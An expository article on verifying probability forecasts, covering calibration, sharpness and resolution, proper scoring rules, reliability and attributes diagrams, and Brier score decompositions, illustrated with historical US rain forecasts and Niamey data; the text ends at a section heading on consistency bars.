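# Reliability diagrams and calibration checks for probabilistic forecasts, and what they do not show about sharpness

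## What a probability forecast claims and how it can be judged

A probability forecast states how likely a defined event is, as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Weather services issue such forecasts for rain, statisticians for elections, and financial risk managers for portfolio values. The Bank of England has also issued them for inflation. People who rely on these forecasts need a way to tell good forecasters from poor ones. Meteorologists call this forecast verification, and Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, credit them with developing much of its methodology.

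The forecast event has to be definite enough for everyone to agree afterwards on whether it happened. "Rain tomorrow" is too vague until someone has specified the place, the hours and the smallest amount that counts.

### Why one outcome settles so little

If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain for Tuesday and Tuesday stays dry, that does not prove the forecast wrong, because the forecast also gave a 30% chance of no rain. Rain would not have proved the 70% right either, since it would have been just as consistent with a forecast of 60% or 95%. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%.

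A single outcome carries a little evidence when two forecasters disagree. Suppose one forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday, a rival gave 20%, and the day was dry. The rival had given the dry day a probability of 0.8 and the other forecaster 0.3, so the outcome favours the rival by 8 to 3. Evidence of that strength often arises by chance. An evaluator also cannot compare the 70% with the true probability of rain that Tuesday. Gneiting and his co-authors stress that the true distribution is hypothetical and that an evaluator has only the forecasts and the outcomes.

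Evaluators judge probability forecasts in sets. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, also recommends this. They collect all the days with a 70% forecast of rain and count how many were wet. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 70 of 100 such days should be wet. If only 40 were wet, and the days were independent of one another, the shortfall would be more than six standard deviations, which is strong evidence of miscalibration. Because the count describes the whole group, it doesn't show whether 70% was the right figure for any one day.

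The method also needs many forecasts, and in some subjects there are few. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues discuss this problem for American presidential elections, using the 2020 forecasts of the Economist and FiveThirtyEight as examples. A forecaster who made one national forecast every four years would need 400 years to collect a hundred.

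### Events, quantities and the base rate

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as tomorrow's wind speed, rather than a yes-or-no event. The forecaster then issues a predictive distribution, which gives a probability to every range of values the quantity might take. Forecasters usually write it as a cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that the quantity is at or below x. The distribution also gives the probability of the event that the quantity exceeds any chosen threshold. For example, the probability of wind above 10 metres per second is 1 − F(10).

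The base rate of an event is its overall frequency in the record. If rain fell on 30 of 100 days, the base rate of rain is 30%. A climatological forecast gives the long-run frequency of an event, or the long-run distribution of a quantity, and is the same every time. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of the maximum temperature in Seattle on Independence Day. A climatological forecaster would slightly smooth the local record of past 4 July maxima and issue the result. This requires no knowledge of this year's weather, and the forecasts will match the observed frequencies as long as the future resembles the record.

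### Two forecasters in one city

In an invented city, it rains on 30 days out of 100. Ana forecasts the base rate, 30%, every morning. Ben looks at the weather charts and forecasts either a 10% or a 60% chance of rain.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Ben | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Ben | 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

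Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, since it rained exactly as often as each of them said it would. Calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, so nobody can assess it until the outcomes are known.

Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. A sharp forecaster issues narrow distributions for a quantity and probabilities far from the base rate for an event. Ben's forecasts are somewhat sharp and Ana's are not sharp at all, which an evaluator could tell without knowing the outcomes.

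Resolution is how much the observed frequency differs between occasions with different forecasts. Rain fell on 10% of one group of Ben's days and on 60% of the other, so his forecasts separate drier days from wetter ones. Ana gives the same forecast every day, so her forecasts have no resolution. A resident deciding whether to take an umbrella learns more from Ben's forecasts than from Ana's, which only repeat what the city's records already show.

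For perfectly calibrated forecasts of events, sharpness and resolution are equivalent, because the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies and so are equally spread out. The two can differ when calibration fails. Suppose Ben ignores his charts and assigns the same sixty 10% forecasts and forty 60% forecasts to days at random. His sharpness is unchanged, but rain now falls on about 30% of the days in each group, so he has lost his resolution. Suppose instead that he uses the charts but forecasts more cautiously, saying 20% where he used to say 10% and 45% where he used to say 60%. His forecasts are less sharp and no longer calibrated, but their resolution is unchanged because they still divide the days into the same two groups. Anyone with a record of these forecasts could correct them by replacing each probability with the frequency of rain on the days he gave it, which is called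 recalibration. Recalibration could not restore the resolution of the random forecasts, because they contain no information about which days will be rainy.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a single number, which evaluators then average over many occasions. Here the number is a penalty, so lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the best-known rule while he was at the US Weather Bureau. In its simplest form, for a stated probability p and an outcome y that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the penalty is

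Brier score = (p − y)².

The average penalty runs from 0 for a forecaster who is always certain and right to 1 for one who is always certain and wrong. Ana's penalty is 0.7² = 0.49 on each of the 30 rainy days and 0.3² = 0.09 on each of the 70 dry ones, for a total of 21 and an average of 0.21. Ben's penalties total 5.4 over his 10% days and 9.6 over his 60% days, for an average of 0.15. If he assigns his forecasts to days at random, his average is about 0.27, worse than Ana's. The nervous Ben averages 0.165. He still beats Ana, even though neither of his forecasts now matches the frequency of rain that follows it, while her 30% matches the overall frequency exactly. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, makes the general point that poor calibration can worsen one forecaster's score less than poor resolution worsens another's. The Brier score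 splits into parts that measure calibration and resolution separately.

A rule is proper if forecasters get their lowest expected penalty by stating what they believe. In symbols, let S(P, Q) be the expected penalty for someone who believes the distribution Q and announces P. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p expects a penalty of

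q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster's choice of p does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p = q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 instead raises the expected penalty to 0.25.

Plausible rules can fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a dishonest forecast of 1, so the rule would encourage forecasters to overstate their certainty. Gneiting and Raftery show that the corresponding rule for quantities, which rewards a forecaster by the probability density at the observed value, is also improper.

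Two other proper rules appear throughout the literature. The logarithmic score is

logarithmic score = −log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, or for a quantity the probability density there. Its difference from the Brier score shows in the treatment of confident mistakes. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.98, close to its ceiling. The logarithmic penalty is 4.6 with natural logarithms, and it grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero.

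The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies to quantities:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The indicator 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the observed value y is at or below the threshold x, and 0 otherwise. The integrand at each threshold is therefore the Brier score for the event "at or below x", and the CRPS adds these scores up over all thresholds. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 6 and 10 degrees, and the temperature turns out to be 9. The stated probability is 0.5 at every threshold between 6 and 10, so the Brier score there is 0.25. It is zero everywhere else, so the CRPS is 4 × 0.25, or 1 degree. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, so a forecast of exactly 6 degrees would have scored 3 degrees. Because the Brier score is proper, honest probabilities give the best expected score at each threshold and therefore the best expected total,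 which makes the CRPS proper too.

Published scores follow different conventions. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards, for which higher is better, while most recent authors write them as penalties. Gneiting and Raftery also sum the squared errors over every possible outcome, so for rain they count "rain" and "no rain" separately and get twice the figure above. A Brier score can also be low simply because the event is rare. Where rain falls on 2% of days, a forecaster who always says 2% averages about 0.02. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is.

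### The same words for different things

Authors use these terms in different ways. In meteorology, "reliability" means calibration, not that a user can depend on the forecast. *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide from the Met Office, the British weather service, opens with a warning that "reliability" and "sharpness" have specialist definitions. Some meteorologists use "calibration" to mean recalibration, the act of correcting forecasts. In conformal prediction, a family of methods for putting ranges around a model's predictions, "calibration" refers to a guarantee about how often the ranges contain the outcome. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) separates this sense from the others.

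"Sharpness" causes the most confusion because it is used for different quantities. Gneiting and his co-authors use it for a property of the forecasts alone. Bröcker mentions in a footnote that the resolution part of a score is also called the "sharpness term", and *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) calls the same part "resolution (or sharpness)". That quantity depends on outcomes, and a larger value is better. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, uses the name for another part of the Brier score, taken from a decomposition that Sanders published in 1963. This part is the average variance of the outcomes among occasions with the same forecast. It also depends on outcomes, but a smaller value is better. In the example where Ben assigns his forecasts at random, they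 are as sharp as before by the definition of Gneiting and his co-authors, but have no sharpness by the usage in Bröcker's footnote.

Definitions of sharpness that don't depend on outcomes still differ a little. *Forecast verification* describes sharp forecasts as probabilities near 0 or 1, while the Met Office describes them as probabilities away from the observed frequency of the event. The difference is large for an event with a base rate of 2%, because the climatological forecast of 2% is sharp under the first definition but not the second.

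Many authors treat "resolution" and "discrimination" as synonyms. *Attributes of Forecast Quality*, from the Developmental Testbed Center, an American centre for testing weather models, uses "resolution" for how outcomes differ when the forecast differs and "discrimination" for how forecasts differ when the outcome differs.

### What a passed check leaves open

Ana would pass any check that compares her stated probabilities with observed frequencies, and so would anyone else with access to the city's records. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) nevertheless observes that methods for assessing calibration are more widely discussed than methods for assessing sharpness. Proper scores combine calibration and sharpness in one number, which can improve when a forecaster becomes sharper but less well calibrated. For that reason, *Probabilistic AI models outperform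 numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) includes separate calibration checks alongside the scores.

Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, describes accurate forecasts as free of systematic mistakes and rich in information. Gneiting and his co-authors similarly say that forecasters should aim to be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. A calibration check looks for systematic mistakes but does not measure the forecasts' sharpness or information content, so an evaluator must measure more than calibration before anyone relies on the forecasts.

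## Rain probabilities in the United States: building the diagram and splitting the score

American forecasters issued numerical rain probabilities decades before the practice became national. Stallard's *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* mentions a Weather Bureau office in Roswell, New Mexico, that issued them for the Pecos Valley in 1920. The Travelers Weather Service began issuing them in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955, and government offices in Los Angeles and San Francisco followed in 1956 and 1957. In 1965 the Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, began adding a probability of precipitation to its public forecasts nationwide. Murphy and Winkler (1973) recall in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* that some forecasters and some of the public resisted at first. By the time they wrote, both groups seemed to consider the probabilities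 an important part of the forecast.

The event is at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a point in the forecast area during a stated period. In practice, the official rain gauge is used to decide whether it happened. In *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Winkler and Murphy (1975) report a questionnaire given to almost 700 forecasters, in which only 40.1% preferred this official definition. Another 35.6% preferred the probability of rain somewhere in the area, and 14.5% preferred the share of the area that they expected to get wet. Rain somewhere in a city is at least as likely as rain at any one gauge, so a forecaster who has the whole city in mind will tend to give probabilities that look too high when checked against the gauge.

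Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, used results from the national programme and separate experiments. They concluded that weather forecasters can state reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. Weather Bureau figures for April 1967 to March 1968 support this conclusion. The review *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reproduces three curves from this record, each based on more than 16,800 forecasts. Stated probabilities and observed frequencies differed by an average of 3 percentage points for the period immediately after the forecast, and by only 5 points for the third period ahead. Murphy told the reviewers that he attributed this agreement to the forecasters' growing experience with probabilities and to the fact that these were real forecasts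 made on the job.

### Building the diagram

Stallard and his colleagues at the Philadelphia office ran a trial from February 1963 to January 1965, just before the national programme began, and published the counts. They forecast measurable precipitation at the city's international airport in 12-hour periods. One of their tables covers 1,462 forecasts for the period 12 to 24 hours after the weather map the forecaster used.

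To draw a reliability diagram, an evaluator first groups the forecasts by stated probability. The Philadelphia forecasters mostly used steps of 10%, so most of their forecasts already fell into groups. Stallard put everything above 90% into one group and everything below 10% into another. He divided the few 15% and 25% forecasts equally between the neighbouring groups, so some counts contain halves. The evaluator then counts the wet periods in each group and divides by the number of forecasts in that group.

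| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Wet periods | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% (average 2%) | 781 | 22 | 3% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 20.5 | 10% |
| 20% | 157 | 30.5 | 19% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 22 | 33% |
| 40% | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| 50% | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| 60% | 61 | 37 | 61% |
| 70% | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 80% | 35 | 28 | 80% |
| 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| Above 90% | 18 | 16 | 89% |

Each row becomes one point, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, so the 70% group is at 70 across and 69 up. The diagonal from bottom left to top right marks perfect calibration. Up to 80%, every Philadelphia point lies within 3 percentage points of the diagonal. The top two points fall further below it, but they represent only 59 forecasts in total, so chance could explain part of the gap.

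The last step is to add a histogram, usually in a corner of the figure, with one bar for each group. It shows how often each probability was forecast, which the points do not show. In Philadelphia the lowest group has by far the tallest bar, with 53% of all forecasts, while forecasts of 40%, 50% and 60% together make up only 9%. The forecasters were usually confident that a period would be dry. The histogram also shows how many cases each point is based on.

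Stallard wrote that forecasters could get excellent agreement with the observed frequency by always stating a figure near the climatological average, but that this "would serve very little purpose". The diagram for such a forecaster has a single point and a single bar, and even that point can miss the diagonal. In Philadelphia, the average chance of rain over the previous twenty years was 22.5%, but rain fell in only 17.9% of the periods in the table, so a forecaster who always said 22.5% would have been 4.6 points too high.

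### Four ways to miss the diagonal

Miscalibrated forecasts tend to produce one of four patterns. The invented frequencies below illustrate each one for a forecaster who uses only three probabilities.

| Pattern | Rain after 20% | Rain after 50% | Rain after 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overforecasting | 10% | 35% | 65% |
| Underforecasting | 35% | 65% | 90% |
| Overconfidence | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Underconfidence | 5% | 50% | 95% |

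An overforecaster states probabilities that are too high throughout, so the points lie below the diagonal. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe eight forecasters in Salt Lake City who made 1,095 forecasts in 1951 and overstated the chance of rain over most of the range. They suggest that the forecasters may have been hedging, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. Underforecasting puts the points above the diagonal. The Philadelphia forecasts were slightly too low at longer range. Between 36 and 48 hours ahead, the average stated chance was 16%, and it rained 18% of the time.

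Overconfident forecasters give low probabilities that are too low and high probabilities that are too high, so the points form a line that is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it somewhere in the middle. Root found this pattern in 4,138 rain forecasts that he published in 1962. Underconfidence gives a line steeper than the diagonal. Ben, who cautiously forecast 20% and 45%, was underconfident.

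Psychologists often use "overconfidence" for a curve that lies below the diagonal everywhere. In many of their experiments, people choose one of two answers and then state the probability that they chose correctly. That probability is never below 50%, so only the upper half of the diagram is used, and in that half an overconfident curve lies entirely below the diagonal.

A pattern in the diagram can also come from how the event is defined. It was unclear whether forecasters in Hartford had meant to count a trace of rain, less than 0.01 inch, so Winkler and Murphy analysed the same year of forecasts with and without traces counted as rain. The 3,174 six-hour forecasts looked too high when traces did not count, and the 2,936 twelve-hour forecasts looked too low when they did. The other two combinations showed very good calibration.

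### Splitting the Brier score

The points and the histogram are enough to calculate the Brier score. Murphy showed in 1973 how to divide the score into three parts, two of which correspond to distances in the diagram. His derivation was lengthy, as Siegert remarks in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, but the same result can be derived in two steps.

Suppose a forecaster uses a limited set of probabilities. The forecast is p_k on n_k of the N occasions, and the event occurs on a fraction o_k of those occasions. The base rate over all N occasions is o.

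In group k, a share o_k of the occasions have a penalty of (1 − p_k)² and the rest have a penalty of p_k². The average penalty in the group is therefore

o_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − o_k)p_k²
= (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k).

The algebra is the same as in the proof that the Brier score is proper, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. The first part is the squared vertical distance from the point to the diagonal. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which is zero only if the event always or never followed that forecast. Yates (1982) credits this two-part version to Sanders in *External Correspondence*.

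The second step divides the within-group variance. Averaged over all occasions, o_k(1 − o_k) equals o minus the average of o_k², because the average of the o_k is the base rate. The average of (o_k − o)² is the average of o_k² minus o². Adding the two gives o − o², so

average of o_k(1 − o_k) = o(1 − o) − average of (o_k − o)².

Putting both steps together, with each group weighted by its share of the forecasts,

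Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first sum is the reliability term. It measures miscalibration, so lower is better, and it is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The second sum is resolution, which measures how far the points lie above or below the base rate and lowers the score. The last term is uncertainty, the variance of the outcomes. The forecaster has no control over it, and it is largest, at 0.25, for an event that happens half the time.

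The split is exact when every forecast in a group has the same value. If an evaluator groups forecasts into ranges, the three parts no longer add up to the score. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe) derives two more terms that make up the difference.

Yates uses two invented diagnosticians to show why uncertainty should be considered separately. The first has the better Brier score, 0.13 against 0.23, but only 10% of the first one's patients had the disease, against 45% of the second one's. Uncertainty, which is the score for always stating the base rate, is 0.09 for the first group of patients and 0.2475 for the second. The first diagnostician therefore did worse than the base rate by 0.04, and the second did better by 0.0175.

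### Forecasters A, B, C and D

Suppose four forecasters predict rain for the same 100 days, 30 of which turn out rainy. A, like Ana, says 30% every day. B splits the days in half and says 10% for one half and 50% for the other. C says 0% on 60 days, all of which turn out dry, and 75% on the other 40. D groups the days as C does but says 20% for the 60 and 95% for the 40.

| Forecaster | Forecasts and rainy days | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score |
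|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% on 100 days (30 rainy) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 10% on 50 days (5 rainy), 50% on 50 days (25 rainy) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| C | 0% on 60 days (0 rainy), 75% on 40 days (30 rainy) | 0 | 0.135 | 0.075 |
| D | 20% on 60 days (0 rainy), 95% on 40 days (30 rainy) | 0.04 | 0.135 | 0.115 |

Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for all four, because they forecast the same days. B's two groups have observed frequencies of 10% and 50%, each 20 points from the base rate, so its resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. C's groups are 30 and 45 points from the base rate, so its resolution is 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.135. D has the same groups as C and therefore the same resolution, but both of its probabilities are 20 points too high, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to its score.

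In a reliability diagram, the points for A, B and C all lie exactly on the diagonal. Judging only by distance from the diagonal would rank these three equal and D last. D ranks second on the Brier score, well ahead of A and B, because its extra resolution outweighs its miscalibration penalty. This ranking is based on the average penalty, and a user with one particular decision to make could rank the four differently.

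Perfect resolution would place every point on the top or bottom edge of the diagram, since each forecast probability would be followed by rain either every time or never. Real forecasters rarely come close. Murphy and Winkler's 1977 paper included a diagram for a Chicago forecaster who predicted precipitation 12 hours ahead. Yates redrew it and noted that the forecaster came much closer to perfect calibration than to perfect resolution.

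The Philadelphia counts show the same pattern. If the forecasts in the top group averaged 98%, the reliability term is about 0.0004, resolution is 0.058 and uncertainty is 0.147, for a Brier score of 0.090. Miscalibration added almost nothing to the score, so any large improvement would have had to come from better distinguishing wet periods from dry ones.

The forecasts became less skillful at longer range mainly because they lost resolution. Stallard compared them with a constant forecast of 22.5%. They improved on its Brier score by 41% at 12 to 24 hours ahead, 33% at 24 to 36 hours and 5% at 36 to 48 hours. Meanwhile, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency grew only from 1 percentage point to 4. Stallard attributed about 4 of the 36 percentage points of lost improvement to miscalibration and the other 32 to weaker separation of wet from dry periods.

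### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each of D's probabilities with the observed frequency of rain. It never rained when D forecast 20%, and it rained on three out of four days when D forecast 95%, so 20% becomes 0% and 95% becomes 75%. This makes D's forecasts identical to C's and lowers the Brier score from 0.115 to 0.075, a drop equal to the reliability term.

The same correction leaves A's forecasts unchanged, because it rained on 30% of the days when A forecast a 30% chance. To turn A's forecasts into C's, somebody would have to pick 60 dry days out of the 100, and A's forecasts don't help with that because they are all the same. Similarly, B's record shows that 5 of the 50 days with a 10% forecast were wet, but it offers no way to tell in advance which ones.

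Recalibration gives all the days with the same forecast the same new value, so it cannot divide them into smaller groups. According to the forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert, statistical correction can in principle always restore reliability, but it cannot improve resolution. In practice, recalibration works only if the past record is a fair guide to future forecasts. If D started stating lower probabilities after seeing the record, the old correction would make the new forecasts worse. An evaluator also needs enough past forecasts of each value to estimate how often rain follows it.

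Siegert uses recalibration to give Murphy's three terms a simpler meaning. He calculates the Brier score for the forecasts as issued, for the recalibrated forecasts and for the climatological forecast. Then

reliability term = issued − recalibrated
resolution = climatological − recalibrated
uncertainty = climatological.

For D these are 0.115 − 0.075 = 0.04, 0.21 − 0.075 = 0.135, and 0.21. Resolution is the amount by which a forecaster would beat climatology with corrected labels. For A all three scores are 0.21, so the first two differences are zero.

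The same subtraction works for other scores and other reference forecasts, and Siegert warns that the long-run average is often too weak a reference. For example, he used the CRPS to score forecasts of European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009, each made from an ensemble of 24 model runs. Their resolution was 0.079 degrees relative to the long-run distribution. But summers had been getting warmer, and a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature also beat the long-run distribution. Resolution fell to 0.043 degrees relative to this simple forecast, so almost half of the apparent information was available from the previous summer's temperature.

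The same notation gives a short proof that sharpness, measured by variance, equals resolution when forecasts are calibrated. If p_k = o_k in every group, the average forecast equals the base rate, and the variance of the stated probabilities is

Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o)² = Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − o)²,

which is resolution. For B both are 0.04, and for C both are 0.135. For the nearly calibrated Philadelphia forecasts the variance is 0.063, close to their resolution of 0.058.

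Ben's random forecasts had a variance of 0.06 and a resolution of about zero. But forecasts can be miscalibrated even when the two numbers are equal. D's forecasts had a variance of 0.135, the same as their resolution, because raising both probabilities by 20 points did not change their spread.

### The attributes diagram

Hsu and Murphy's attributes diagram adds lines to the reliability diagram so that a reader can judge resolution and skill from the same figure. Kröner, Rust and colleagues (2015) explain its parts in *RelDiag*, the documentation for a program that draws it. The no-resolution line is horizontal, at the height of the base rate, o. If every point lay on it, rain would be equally frequent whatever the forecast. A vertical line at the base rate crosses it on the diagonal, at the single point for the climatological forecast. The two lines cut off a rectangle in the top left corner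 whose area is the uncertainty, o(1 − o). With a base rate of 30%, the rectangle is 0.3 wide and 0.7 high.

The remaining line, the no-skill line, separates groups that improve on climatology from groups that do worse. Skill here means the Brier skill score, the proportion by which a forecaster reduces the Brier score of the climatological forecast. Since that forecast scores o(1 − o), Murphy's split gives

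skill = 1 − Brier score / [o(1 − o)]
= (resolution − reliability term) / uncertainty.

A has no skill, B has 19%, D has 45% and C has 64%.

Each group adds to the numerator in proportion to

(o_k − o)² − (p_k − o_k)².

This is positive when the point is further from the horizontal line than from the diagonal, measuring both distances vertically. Factoring the difference of squares turns it into

(p_k − o)(2o_k − p_k − o).

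The expression is zero when p_k = o, which is the vertical line, or when

o_k = (p_k + o)/2.

The second equation describes the no-skill line, which passes through the climatological point with a slope of one half, halfway between the horizontal line and the diagonal. Groups contribute positively to skill if they lie above the no-skill line and to the right of the vertical line, or below the no-skill line and to the left of the vertical line. Authors usually shade these two areas.

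With a base rate of 30%, a group of days with a 50% forecast helps the forecaster's score only if it rains on more than 40% of them. It rained on half the days in B's 50% group, so that group helps. Both of D's points also lie in the shaded areas, even though they are 20 percentage points off the diagonal. The 20% forecasts help if it rains on fewer than 25% of those days, and it rained on none. The 95% forecasts help if it rains on more than 62.5% of those days, and it rained on 75%.

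Suppose it had rained on 35% of the days with a 50% forecast. Those days would have been wetter than average, so the forecast would have contained some information, but the point would fall below the no-skill line and the group would score worse than a constant forecast of 30%. If the forecaster corrected 50% to 35%, the point would move to the diagonal and the group would add to the skill score. The no-skill line applies to the forecasts as issued, so a point on the wrong side of it may still reflect useful information that was given the wrong probability. Total skill is the weighted sum over all groups, so a forecaster can have a point or two outside the shaded areas and still beat climatology.

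### Yates's covariance split

Yates complained in 1982 that researchers typically emphasised calibration, perhaps to the neglect of more important qualities. His own split of the Brier score needs no groups and works even if every forecast has a different value. It starts from a standard fact: the average of a squared difference is the variance of the difference plus the square of its average. Applied to forecasts p and outcomes y, and with the variance written out, this gives

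Brier score = Var(y) + Var(p) − 2 Cov(p, y) + (average p − o)².

Var(y) is again the uncertainty. The last term measures calibration in the large, which compares only the average forecast with the base rate and so is a much weaker requirement than calibration at each stated value. The cautious Ben meets it exactly because his 20% and 45% forecasts average 30%, the base rate, even though he was miscalibrated at both values. D fails it because its average forecast is 50%.

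The covariance is the base-rate variance multiplied by the difference between the average forecasts on wet and dry days. Yates regarded this term as central to forecasting skill. C's forecasts average 75% on wet days and about 11% on dry ones, so C's covariance is 0.64 × 0.21, or 0.135. A's covariance is zero because A always forecasts 30%.

The variance of the forecasts, Var(p), raises the score, but a forecaster who reduces it to zero by never changing the forecast, as A does, also reduces the covariance to zero. Yates advised keeping the variance as small as possible for a given covariance, so that the forecasts vary only with the signs of rain.

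Hebling Vieira rearranged the formula in 2026 to remove this difficulty. With s_p and s_y for the standard deviations of forecasts and outcomes, his version is

Brier score = (s_p − s_y)² + 2[s_p s_y − Cov(p, y)] + (average p − o)².

Multiplying out the first two parts gives Yates's terms. The first and last parts are squares, and the middle one cannot be negative because a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. All three are therefore penalties, and they are all zero only if the forecaster says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one.

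| Forecaster | Variance mismatch | Covariance deficit | Calibration in the large | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| B | 0.067 | 0.103 | 0 | 0.170 |
| C | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.075 |
| D | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.115 |

A's constant forecast makes Var(p) as small as possible but has the largest variance mismatch of the four. D's row differs from C's only in the last penalty, because D's error was the same 20 points every day. A smaller covariance deficit does not always mean that a forecaster is better at telling wet days from dry ones. A's deficit is zero only because s_p is zero, and B's is 0.103 even though B tells wet days from dry ones better than A does.

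## Rain at Niamey: chance, bins and two equally calibrated forecasts

The Philadelphia forecasters mostly used steps of 10%, so their 1,462 forecasts were easy to group. Grouping is harder for forecasts from computers, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and for the many records that are much shorter. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, studied a record with both difficulties, a set of one-day-ahead rain probabilities for Niamey, the capital of Niger, covering the 92 days from July to September 2016.

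Four methods supplied a forecast for each day. ENS uses an ensemble of 52 weather simulations run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and its probability of rain is the share of them with rain at Niamey. EMOS (ensemble model output statistics) is a statistical correction of the same ensemble, fitted to its recent forecasts and their outcomes. EPC (extended probabilistic climatology) is the frequency of rain in other years within two days of the same date, so it changes slowly over the season.

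The remaining method, Logistic, is a regression formula that turns the previous two days' rainfall at a few other places into a probability of rain at Niamey. It uses no weather model. Rain systems in the region usually travel from east to west, so heavy rain about 900 km to the east raises the chance of rain at Niamey the next day from about 50% to 71%.

### Nine, ten or eleven bins

When nearly every forecast has a different value, an evaluator has to sort the forecasts into ranges, or bins, before counting outcomes. Evaluators often use ten bins of equal width, but there is rarely a good reason to prefer ten to nine or eleven. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the diagram for the EMOS forecasts with nine, ten and eleven bins, and the three versions looked drastically different. The ten-bin version has a sharp upward spike, which they give as an example of what happens when bins contain few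 forecasts.

Six invented forecasts can reproduce the effect. Suppose a forecaster gives chances of rain of 18.5%, 19%, 23%, 26%, 31% and 32% on six days, and it rains only after the 23% and 26% forecasts.

| Number of bins | Bin that contains 25% | Forecasts in it | Rainy days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22.2% to 33.3% | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 20% to 30% | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 11 | 18.2% to 27.3% | 4 | 2 | 50% |

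The forecasts and the weather are the same in every row, but the point near 25% jumps from 50% to 100% and back.

Dimitriadis and colleagues found that reliability diagrams are still unstable when each bin holds the same number of forecasts, typically because several forecasts share the exact value where one bin ends and the next begins. This can happen even in large data sets. Numbers calculated from the bins are also unstable, including the reliability term of Murphy's decomposition and the expected calibration error common in machine learning.

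Using many bins makes each point noisy, while using few averages together forecasts that may behave differently. With a fixed number of bins, this averaging error remains however long the record grows. In theory, the number of bins should grow with the cube root of the number of forecasts. Taking the cube root itself and rounding up gives five bins for 92 forecasts, or about 18 forecasts in each.

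### How far chance moves a point

With ten bins, the Niamey record has about nine forecasts per bin. Suppose a bin contains ten forecasts of exactly 70%, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the days are independent. The probability of k rainy days is then

C(10, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of ten.

| Rainy days | 4 or fewer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
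|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 4.7% | 10.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The point is exactly on the diagonal only 27% of the time and at least 20 percentage points away 30% of the time. The standard deviation of the observed frequency is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or 14.5 percentage points. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of forecasts, so it falls to 4.6 points for 100 forecasts and 1.4 points for 1,000.

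### Consistency bars and confidence bands

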